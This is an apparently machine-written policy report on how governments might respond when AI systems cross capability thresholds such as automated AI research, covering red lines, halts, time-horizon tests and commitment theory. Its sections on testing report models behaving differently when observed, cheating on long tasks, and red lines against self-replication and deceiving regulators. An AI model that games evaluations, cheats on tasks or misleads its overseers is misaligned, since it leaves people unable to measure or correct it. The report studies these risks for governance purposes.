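# Negotiated international responses or automatic shutdown when AI systems cross critical thresholds

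## Thresholds, red lines and the range of responses

Governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed limits on what artificial intelligence systems should be able, or allowed, to do. They disagree about what should happen once a system passes such a limit. Some want a response that is fixed in advance and takes effect automatically, while others want the parties to negotiate a response afterwards. The disagreement matters most for systems that can do AI research, because they may change during the negotiations.

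Suppose a company has just trained a new model that, in a test, does most of the work of building its successor, proposing experiments, writing and running the code, and choosing which changes to keep. Nobody outside the company uses the model yet. A company in a rival state is some months behind, and that state's government hears of the result within days. Both governments must decide how to respond, and neither knows what the other will do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats a closely related situation as a problem in game theory, in which each party chooses whether to start self-improvement while another party makes the same choice. He also argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

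### The basic terms

A threshold is a stated level of capability, computing power or pace of development, or a stated behaviour, that should trigger a specified response. A red line is a threshold that its proponents say no one may ever cross.

Writers use "red line" in two senses. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), it means a prohibition, either on how people use AI or on what the system itself does, such as copying itself or breaking into computers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay inside the line. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats a red line more like a tripwire, a point at which developers or governments respond on a large scale.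 Both kinds of red line need a plan for responding when they are crossed, but a prohibition also calls for proof beforehand.

Many company thresholds are not red lines, because a company can expect to reach them and carry on once safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes safety frameworks that set capability levels at which a developer must act, for instance by tightening information security or pausing deployment.

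The trigger is the finding or event that officially counts as crossing a threshold and starts the response. A model may exceed a threshold for months without starting the response because nobody ran the right test, and a faulty test may start the response when the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

A halt stops the training or development of models, for a time or indefinitely, while a shutdown switches off systems that are already running. In the opening case, a halt on training would leave the new model running on the company's servers, whereas a shutdown would switch it off but leave the staff free to train another.

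### What a response can stop

A government or company can stop a training run, the company's internal use of a model, the model's public release, or the supply of computing power. In the opening case, banning release would have almost no effect, because the model builds its successor inside the company.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Staff may use versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and the systems may have permission to change code and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of release because decisions made during it affect which products exist later and how soon.

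Stopping the next training run would be a stronger restriction than a release ban, but the existing model could still do research. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, therefore treat limits on training, on post-training (further training that refines a finished model) and on inference (running the model) as separate capacities. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, the focus has to move to inference. They also examine a moratorium on making new AI chips. This would come too late for the opening case because it would leave every installed chip in place, but rival states could check it easily because the most advanced chips come from a few dozen large, expensive and fragile factories.

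Companies already use these measures one at a time. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had delayed training its next model, postponed the full internal deployment of another and paused general releases, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### Seven responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What happens | Who could order it | Way back |
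|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | One party tells another about the crossing | The home government, by law for companies and by its own choice towards other states | None; the recipient keeps the information |
| Inspect | Outsiders test the model or visit the data centre | The company by invitation, or its government by law; foreign inspectors need an agreement | Inspectors can leave, but they take their knowledge with them |
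| Consult | Governments discuss the finding and what to do | Either government can ask; neither can compel | Either side can walk out |
| Pause for a fixed time | A chosen activity stops until a set date | The company, a regulator, or states under an agreement | Built in, unless someone extends the pause |
| Restrict | Work continues under limits on computing power, uses or staff access | The company, a regulator or a treaty body | Whoever set the limits can lift them; a lost lead may not return |
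| Halt indefinitely | Training or development stops with no end date | A government at home; several governments together across borders | Someone must decide to restart |
| Shut down | Operators switch off running systems | The operator, or a government with power over the data centre | Easy while the model files survive; copies elsewhere keep running |

An escalation procedure links several of these steps and gives each its own condition or deadline. The steps are only roughly in order of severity, because severity also depends on which activity is restricted. For example, a ninety-day pause in all internal use could cost a company more than a permanent restriction on one product.

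Notification is the only step that cannot be undone, even though it looks harmless. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. A government warning a rival would face the same difficulty, because a message detailed enough to be credible might also reveal part of how to build the system.

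The warning also has to reach the government first. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, said that the United States and China would each need to require their own companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on a threshold for using an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other. Under the state laws that Kwon and Casper examined, companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. A test result that harmed nobody might not count as an incident, and might then appear only in a quarterly summary of internal use.

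The shortest current example of a pause is Anthropic's waiting period, which for 14 days bars staff from using a new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) to help improve later models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, The Straits Times reported.

Restrictions can be narrower than a pause. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that policymakers consider limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and options to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes an indefinite halt. States would refrain from anything that materially advances towards superintelligence,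 on the ground that nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. On that reasoning, it is too dangerous to wait until a threshold has clearly been crossed.

Who can order a shutdown depends partly on hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt development by withholding its key. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated data-centre controls, including kill-switches for chips, as technically ready. They put controls built into the chips themselves in their lowest category, for technology that has no working prototypes.

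### Three choices inside "automatic or negotiated"

The phrase "automatic or negotiated" runs three choices together, and a proposal can answer each of them differently.

Someone has to declare that a threshold has been crossed, whether the company, its government, the rival, an independent evaluator or monitoring software. The company knows the most but also has the most to lose by reporting a crossing. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot reliably establish on their own which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Shifting the burden of proof to the company would ease this problem, because a company that failed to show its model was within the limit would have to stop even if no one had proved a crossing.

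If the leading company keeps working during negotiations, its lead grows each week, and its government has a reason to prolong the talks. If only the leading company has to stop, its rival gains from the delay.

The parties also need a rule for what happens if talks fail, and this rule can matter more than whether the response is labelled automatic or negotiated. Suppose two treaties both let an independent evaluator declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and both then stop internal use of the model for ninety days. Under the first, use resumes on day 91 unless the parties agree to extend the stop. Under the second, the stop continues until they agree to lift it. Both responses begin automatically and continue by negotiation, but a government that wants use to resume can get its way under the first treaty by staying out of the talks, while one that wants the stop to continue can do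 the same under the second.

The case for setting thresholds and responses in advance is that nobody can argue the rule away when a system crosses a threshold. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant worried that lines set too early could hold back beneficial work.

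### Three meanings of control

"Keeping control of AI" may mean that humans can direct, correct and switch off a particular system, that governments can set the pace of development, or that one state can limit what another does with AI. A response that serves one of these aims can undermine another.

If the leading state halts on its own, its engineers gain time to understand the new model and its government sets the pace at home, but the state loses some of its ability to limit its rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a stop or pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wants development to slow enough for companies to build AI safely.

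Barnett and colleagues survey several plans, including one in which states coerce each other by threatening to sabotage each other's most destabilising AI projects. Such a threat might restrain a rival, but it might also drive the work into hidden sites where fewer people could notice a system misbehaving. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed domestic mechanism for controlling the pace of AI development could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

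### Recursive self-improvement and the time available for talks

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents it as a chain in which each AI creates the next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the chain can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and computers, not just a program rewriting its own code, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The test in the opening case shows that one link is possible, but it does not show whether the chain would continue.

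Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism in two parts. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces still better systems. Against this, each further advance tends to take more effort than the last. The balance depends on a quantity they call the returns to research effort, *r*, once AI does all the research:

- if *r* < 1, progress fades over time;
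- if *r* = 1, it continues at the same rate;
- if *r* > 1, it speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1.

The cited central estimates of *r* from three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and a shortage of computing power for experiments, or training runs that last three months or more, could hold progress back.

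The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, by METR's estimate, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast in the year to October 2026 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with human researchers still in charge. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Ten days later, Amodei wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to soon.

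Faster research does not make diplomacy faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, as believing that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and far riskier choice.

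In the opening case, if AI advanced at 1.9 times the earlier rate, ninety days of talks would be long enough for nearly six months' worth of progress at that earlier rate. At ten times the rate, it would be about two and a half years' worth, and the model under discussion might be obsolete before the talks ended. Stopping work during the talks would prevent that only if the rival stopped too, and each side would need some way to check that the other had.

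## Evidence from tests: where a red line could lie and whether a crossing can be seen

If a rival is to stop as well, someone has to detect the crossing and both sides have to believe the evidence. How hard that is depends on what the threshold measures. Proposals use five kinds of measure:

| What the threshold measures | Can anyone see it before the danger arrives? | Can outsiders check it? | How could a developer evade it? |
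|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, often before training begins | Fairly well, from chips, data centres and cloud records | Use more efficient methods, or split the work between sites |
| Measured capability | Sometimes, if someone runs a good test in time | Only with access to the model | Test late, or test a weaker version |
| Observed behaviour | In a test, yes; in real use, only as it happens | Only with access to the model or its logs | Keep few logs; the model may also behave differently in tests |
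| Pace of AI-driven research | Late if judged by results, earlier if judged by forecasts | Only with deep access to the company | Choose a favourable baseline, or credit other causes |
| Harm already done | No | Often, though the cause may stay in dispute | Hide the incident or deny the cause |

Computing power gives the earliest warning, because a company must gather chips and electricity before it can start a large training run. But it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records their concern that better algorithms let developers reach advanced capabilities with less computing power. A computing threshold also would not have revealed Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth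 in training compute as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Harm is often the easiest thing for outsiders to confirm, but by then it is too late to prevent it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of control. People may also disagree about what caused the harm. Participants in London thought it would be hard to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological injury, since effects vary between people and often appear late.

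A model that could copy itself to another server has that capability even if it has never done so. A threshold based on capability can therefore give earlier warning than one based on behaviour, but it needs a test that brings out what the model can do. Developers may themselves announce that a model has crossed a capability threshold, as OpenAI did for cyberattacks in September 2026. OpenAI has also proposed basing thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

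### What the main lists prohibit

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. It sets five lines for AI systems:

- copying or improving themselves unless humans explicitly approve and help, which covers building new systems of similar or greater ability;
- taking actions that unduly increase their own power and influence;
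- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carrying out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently misleading designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other four lines.

The red lines cover both capabilities and behaviour. On copying, cyberattacks and deception, the scientists wrote that no system should "be able to" do these things, so a model that could copy itself but never had would already have crossed the line. On power-seeking, they prohibited only the actions. The first line applies only when human approval and help are missing, so a company could use AI to double its pace of research without crossing it if people approved the work and took part in it.

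The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They expected researchers to turn the red lines into workable tests before there was any meaningful risk that a system would cross one.

The World Economic Forum article of March 2025 lists three properties of a good red line: the prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be severely harmful and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply in the same way everywhere and at all times. The article adds that compliance should take real engineering, not just a simple filter on a model's output. It gives nine examples and acknowledges that some fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its value depends on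 what the user already knows, and laws on defamation and discrimination differ between countries.

Their ban on breaking into computer systems does better on all three properties, but AI agents have already broken it. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents by autonomous agents in 2026. Any unauthorised access is a violation under the Forum's wording, while the IDAIS wording would count the same break-ins only if they caused serious losses. A break-in could therefore violate a treaty that used one wording but not a treaty that used the other, even if both were presented as bans on AI hacking.

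The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but does not specify any. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. It warns of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to the loss of meaningful human control. The organisers gave examples of red lines in a separate set of questions and answers, including bans on letting AI control nuclear launches, on mass surveillance, on self-replication, and on systems that people could not immediately switch off.

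### The dispute over vague lines

One critic, debating the organisers online, objected that almost none of these examples marked a clear point for drastic action. He wrote that AI already helps with mass surveillance and impersonates people, and that systems had arguably crossed the line on weapons too. For self-replication, he saw only rising scores, with no natural place to draw a line. He made up three deliberately bad red lines, including a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs, and argued that nothing in the call ruled them out. He feared that signatories had endorsed very different policies without knowing it.

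The organisers replied that the call was a first step and that scientists and diplomats would need to settle the details. A technical body could then update the definitions as the science changed. They also said that a threshold does not need a natural stopping place. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft pick a tolerable chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and one organiser said he would not mind if they had picked a figure ten times higher or lower.

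That answers the complaint that the lines are arbitrary. It does not help with measurement, because an arbitrary number is useful only if someone can tell which side of it a system is on. *AI governance through global red lines* suggests that policymakers first describe one case that is clearly acceptable and another that clearly isn't, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. According to the article, this should work better for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for power-seeking, where a system might gather resources for a harmless task.

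Self-improvement may be the hardest case. The experts in London noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit has to restrict work that is already under way.

### What a 24-hour threshold would have done

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It could serve as a threshold because it is a single, easily understood number that rises with capability, but its value can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. In June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had passed by illegitimate means.

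Suppose a treaty had required a ninety-day stop in the internal use of any model with a horizon above 24 hours. Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3, 71 or 270 hours. The first figure is less than half the limit, so OpenAI could have carried on. The second is about three times the limit and the third more than eleven times, so either would have required a stop. The governments would have been arguing about which scoring rule to use, and each would have had a preference based on the result.

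Cheating can reasonably be scored as either failure or success. Scoring it as failure limits the figure to what the model achieved legitimately, but a model that cheats more will then look less capable and may score below the limit. If it is scored as success, the figure includes tasks the model may have been unable to do. A government might worry more about a model cheating on work that lasts several days than about either figure.

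A treaty would also have to specify a success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, gives METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% and an hour and a half at 80%, a ratio of eight. If that ratio also held for GPT-5.6 Sol, its three figures would fall to roughly 1.4, 9 and 34 hours at 80%, and only the highest would cross the 24-hour line.

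The estimates are also subject to ordinary statistical error. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 61 hours, so the test could not have shown whether those models were above or below 24 hours even if none of them had cheated. Long tasks are scarce. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more. Even with the larger collection, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times.

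Later corrections to test results can also change whether a model is over a limit. Metavert reports that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours but now lists it at about 12. If the limit had been 13 hours, the first estimate would have made its developer stop work for a reason that the correction later removed.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Rising test scores alone do not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions:

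- one year must bring as much progress as two years at the baseline pace;
- the baseline takes in both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help;
- automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

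Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet it. Between August and November 2026 the company and METR reached a series of different verdicts:

| Date in 2026 | Who judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its risk report | Acceleration less than twofold |
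| September | Anthropic, in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Threshold not reached |
| 5 November | METR, after 11 weeks at the company | Progress about twice as fast; models of July may already have crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a filing for its share offering | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

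The September system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) and METR's November report do not contradict each other, because one gives a minimum and the other a central estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, which doesn't rule out 2. METR's central estimate is 1.9, and METR had newer data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

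The larger difference is that METR's 1.9 measures how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores rose, whatever the cause, while under the policy the cause, the baseline and the future also matter. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings as much progress as nearly 23 months did before, about five weeks short of the required two years. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a range of 18 to almost 34 months, so on size alone the requirement may or may not have been met.

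The condition on cause looks easier to meet. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

The baseline is harder to settle. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. But if AI was already contributing to progress in those years, the comparison understates its effect. The scores also come from tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani note that progress on messier work may have been slower.

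People who saw much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July already had. Zinner writes that METR's evaluators calculated an acceleration of 1.97, just short of a doubling, from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by 15 July. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, concluded after reading the November report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

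Anthropic's filing of 10 November rests on what the company expects from future models and from its overall rate of progress. Relying on expectations allows an earlier response than waiting for test scores. The company had reason to want that, having acknowledged to investors eight days earlier that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. But outsiders cannot check the expectation. Zinner points out that forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic kept out of METR's public report. A rival government asked to halt on this basis would have to trust a forecast it could not read.

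### Other ways to measure the pace

Researchers' productivity is easier to measure than the pace of progress, but Anthropic's policy states that doubling one is not the same as doubling the other. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. Anthropic also stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

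A controlled experiment would normally show how AI affects developers' work, but a comparison group becomes harder to find as developers rely more on AI. METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task when barred from using AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they did something else while the AI worked. METR concluded in February that its central estimate was probably a poor guide to the real effect.

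Outsiders can also look for a change of pace in public test scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Faster gains in scores would not show whether AI was speeding up research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other explanations for a sudden jump in Anthropic's scores. The company might have been catching up with competitors, or might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one model.

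Public scores also come out late. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and the acceleration is much clearer with those models included. A rival state that watched only public releases would have missed the best evidence of the acceleration.

So an outside check depends on access, which for now the company grants on its own terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. METR's November study had much more access, including internal data and staff interviews. Even so, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work, in a statement reproduced in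 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Evaluators can establish more when they have access to a company's private data. METR found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only someone who had seen the private data could have established that. In May, without such data, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, but its criticism was mostly limited to the report's argument and the staff survey behind it.

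### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The Future Society reports that the experts in London said some advanced systems already act differently when they know someone is observing them. Such a model may score below its ability on a capability test, or follow a rule it would break in real use.

Testers can miss frequent violations if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model would break a rule in one of every ten real opportunities, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would then see a violation about once in 200 trials. If they ran 100 independent trials, they would have a 61% chance of seeing none. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be less than 1 in 30,000. A clean result would therefore be almost conclusive if the model never recognised tests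 but very weak evidence if it recognised 95% of them, and the testers may not know which is true.

Bad results remain more informative than good ones when a model may recognize a test, because a model that copies itself during the test has shown that it can. When the result is a score, though, cheating weakens even this kind of evidence. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. That figure measures cheating rather than test recognition, but it means that high scores can mislead as well as low ones.

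More trials won't solve the problem if the model recognises those too. Participants in London recommended that evaluators also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company could help, because the model has less reason to treat that work as a test. However, any violation found there will already have happened. The IDAIS line against deception has the same problem, because a model that misleads its testers well enough also hides that it has crossed the line.

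### Choosing which mistake to risk

A test can establish that a particular model did a particular thing under stated conditions, and sometimes how often. Whether that is enough to stop a company depends on who has to prove what. If a treaty set a limit of 2, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would extend from below the limit to well above it, so Anthropic couldn't prove that it was under the limit and a rival couldn't prove that it was over. The work would have to stop if the burden of proof was on Anthropic, but could continue if it was on the rival.

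The IDAIS scientists put the burden of proof on developers. That could come close to a general halt. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems would stay within a red line. The article accepts this consequence, arguing that the required level of safety should follow from what humanity needs to protect itself, whether or not developers can meet it.

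Setting a red line too low can also do harm. One organiser of the Global Call conceded that banning models at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would probably have been a mistake, though caution was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

Tests can't determine how high to set the limit either. Anthropic chose a doubling of the pace of research. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set its critical level at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, and called for a halt to further development until adequate safeguards existed. A pace of 1.9 times is almost at Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's. The choice depends on how fast a government thinks it can respond and how much benefit it is willing to delay. The United States and China have not yet defined a threshold even for the alerts they plan to exchange.

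Wherever governments set the threshold, they need to allow time for testing as well as talks. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. At twice the earlier pace, AI would advance as much in those 11 weeks as it previously did in about five months, before any talks began. The threshold would therefore have to be at least that far short of the capability governments feared.

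## Evidence from theory: fixed rules, discretion and deterrence

A threshold set well short of the feared capability helps only if the planned response follows. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has already paid to develop it, the model works, and no disaster has happened, so a government that promised a halt may prefer to wait. Economists and political scientists have studied similar choices in flood control, trade and arms control, and their theoretical models help show when a government should commit in advance and when it should decide case by case.

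### Why a company might not believe a promised halt

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once the houses are there, though, the government does best to protect them with costly dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. If people were sure the government would never protect them, they wouldn't live there and nobody would need the dams.

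Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at each moment, it is the best choice given what people have already done. They show that such a policy usually turns out worse than a plan to which the government could commit at the start. Let S be the benefit to society, x₁ and x₂ what people do in two successive periods, and π₂ the government's policy in the second period. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions depend on policy. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

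(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that commits in advance also counts the effect of its policy on the earlier decision:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on people's first decision, multiplied by what that decision is worth to society. It is zero only if people ignore the policy they expect or if their first decision makes no difference to society.

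In the AI case, the first decision is a company's choice to pay for a training run that will probably cross a threshold, and the later policy is the government's response. A company that expects an exemption once the model exists will go ahead. If it were certain of a halt, it might build the safeguards first or train something else. A government that decides only after the crossing ignores how the expected response influences the company's choice, because the company has already made it.

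Governments do sometimes keep to such rules. Once an invention exists, society would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected copying would invent less. Legislators therefore grant patents for a fixed term, and Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously propose cancelling a patent once the invention exists.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. It doesn't require a greedy or short-sighted government. In AI, conflicting interests make it worse, since a government may want the new model for its own army or economy.

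Kydland and Prescott assumed that policymakers know the size and timing of their actions' effects, to show that discretion fails even then. Governments facing an AI threshold know much less, and a rule fixed in advance may require the wrong response. Everyone can see whether a house stands on a flood plain, but METR and Anthropic could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own threshold. A rule can allow for some of this uncertainty. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a rules framework as one in which responses have to follow a plan specified beforehand, and such a plan may set different responses for different findings.

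The government still has to make the rule hard to abandon. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that people believe a threat when its maker cannot back out. A state's threat to halt its own industry is weak by this standard, because carrying it out would hurt that state. Giving other states keys to the data centres would strengthen the threat. So would a rule that the response takes effect unless a vote cancels it, as in the mechanism that could restore United Nations sanctions on Iran. But these arrangements would also make it harder to end a halt triggered by a faulty test.

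### Why treaties allow exceptions

Trade negotiators have long dealt with promises that may become too difficult to keep. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, by Rosendorff and Milner, models two countries that repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how much political pressure each will face in future. An escape clause lets a country temporarily break its obligations if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand. The paper concludes that agreements with such a clause last longer and are easier to reach. If the penalty is too low, countries will use the clause whenever compliance is inconvenient, and if it is too high, a government under severe pressure may abandon the agreement.

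An AI treaty could include escape clauses like those in trade agreements. For example, a state might keep a model running during a halt to defend its hospitals against a cyberattack, and in return admit foreign inspectors or give up some computing power for several months. The comparison with trade is limited because a country can lower a tariff again, whereas a month of recursive self-improvement may produce a system that no later compensation can undo. Escape clauses therefore suit the continued use of an existing model better than the training of a more capable one.

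Such clauses can also bring in states that would otherwise refuse to join. Helfer compares them to insurance in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, because they let a state revise or renounce its commitments if the expected benefits don't appear.

A time limit gives similar protection. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) predicts that states choose limited-duration agreements more often when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when such agreements cost more. A random sample of international agreements strongly supported these predictions. Koremenos (2019) argues that under certain common conditions a limited duration makes a commitment credible. A government can plausibly promise to halt for ninety days even if it dislikes the consequences, but others may doubt a promise to halt permanently.

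States will disagree about how easy it should be to leave an agreement. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that when a state expecting to grow more powerful accepts an agreement that is hard to leave, it gives up the chance to use that power later to get better terms. If two rival states were a few months apart in AI, a leader that expected its lead to grow would want leaving to be easy, and its rival would want it to be hard.

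Fixed rules and flexibility are partly compatible. A halt could start automatically, end after ninety days unless the parties renewed it, and allow exceptions at a set price. A company would then know before training that crossing the threshold would stop its work, and the government would not have to commit itself permanently because of one uncertain test.

### Why a lasting agreement can take longer to reach

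Political scientists often argue that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats may face retaliation later. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepts that this expectation makes agreements easier to enforce but shows that it can also make them harder to reach.

In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Once they have chosen, each can gain in the short run by cheating while the other complies, and if either is caught, both stop cooperating for good. The states will keep to a deal if

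rΔ ≤ min{ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c₂)/(a − (1 − z))]}

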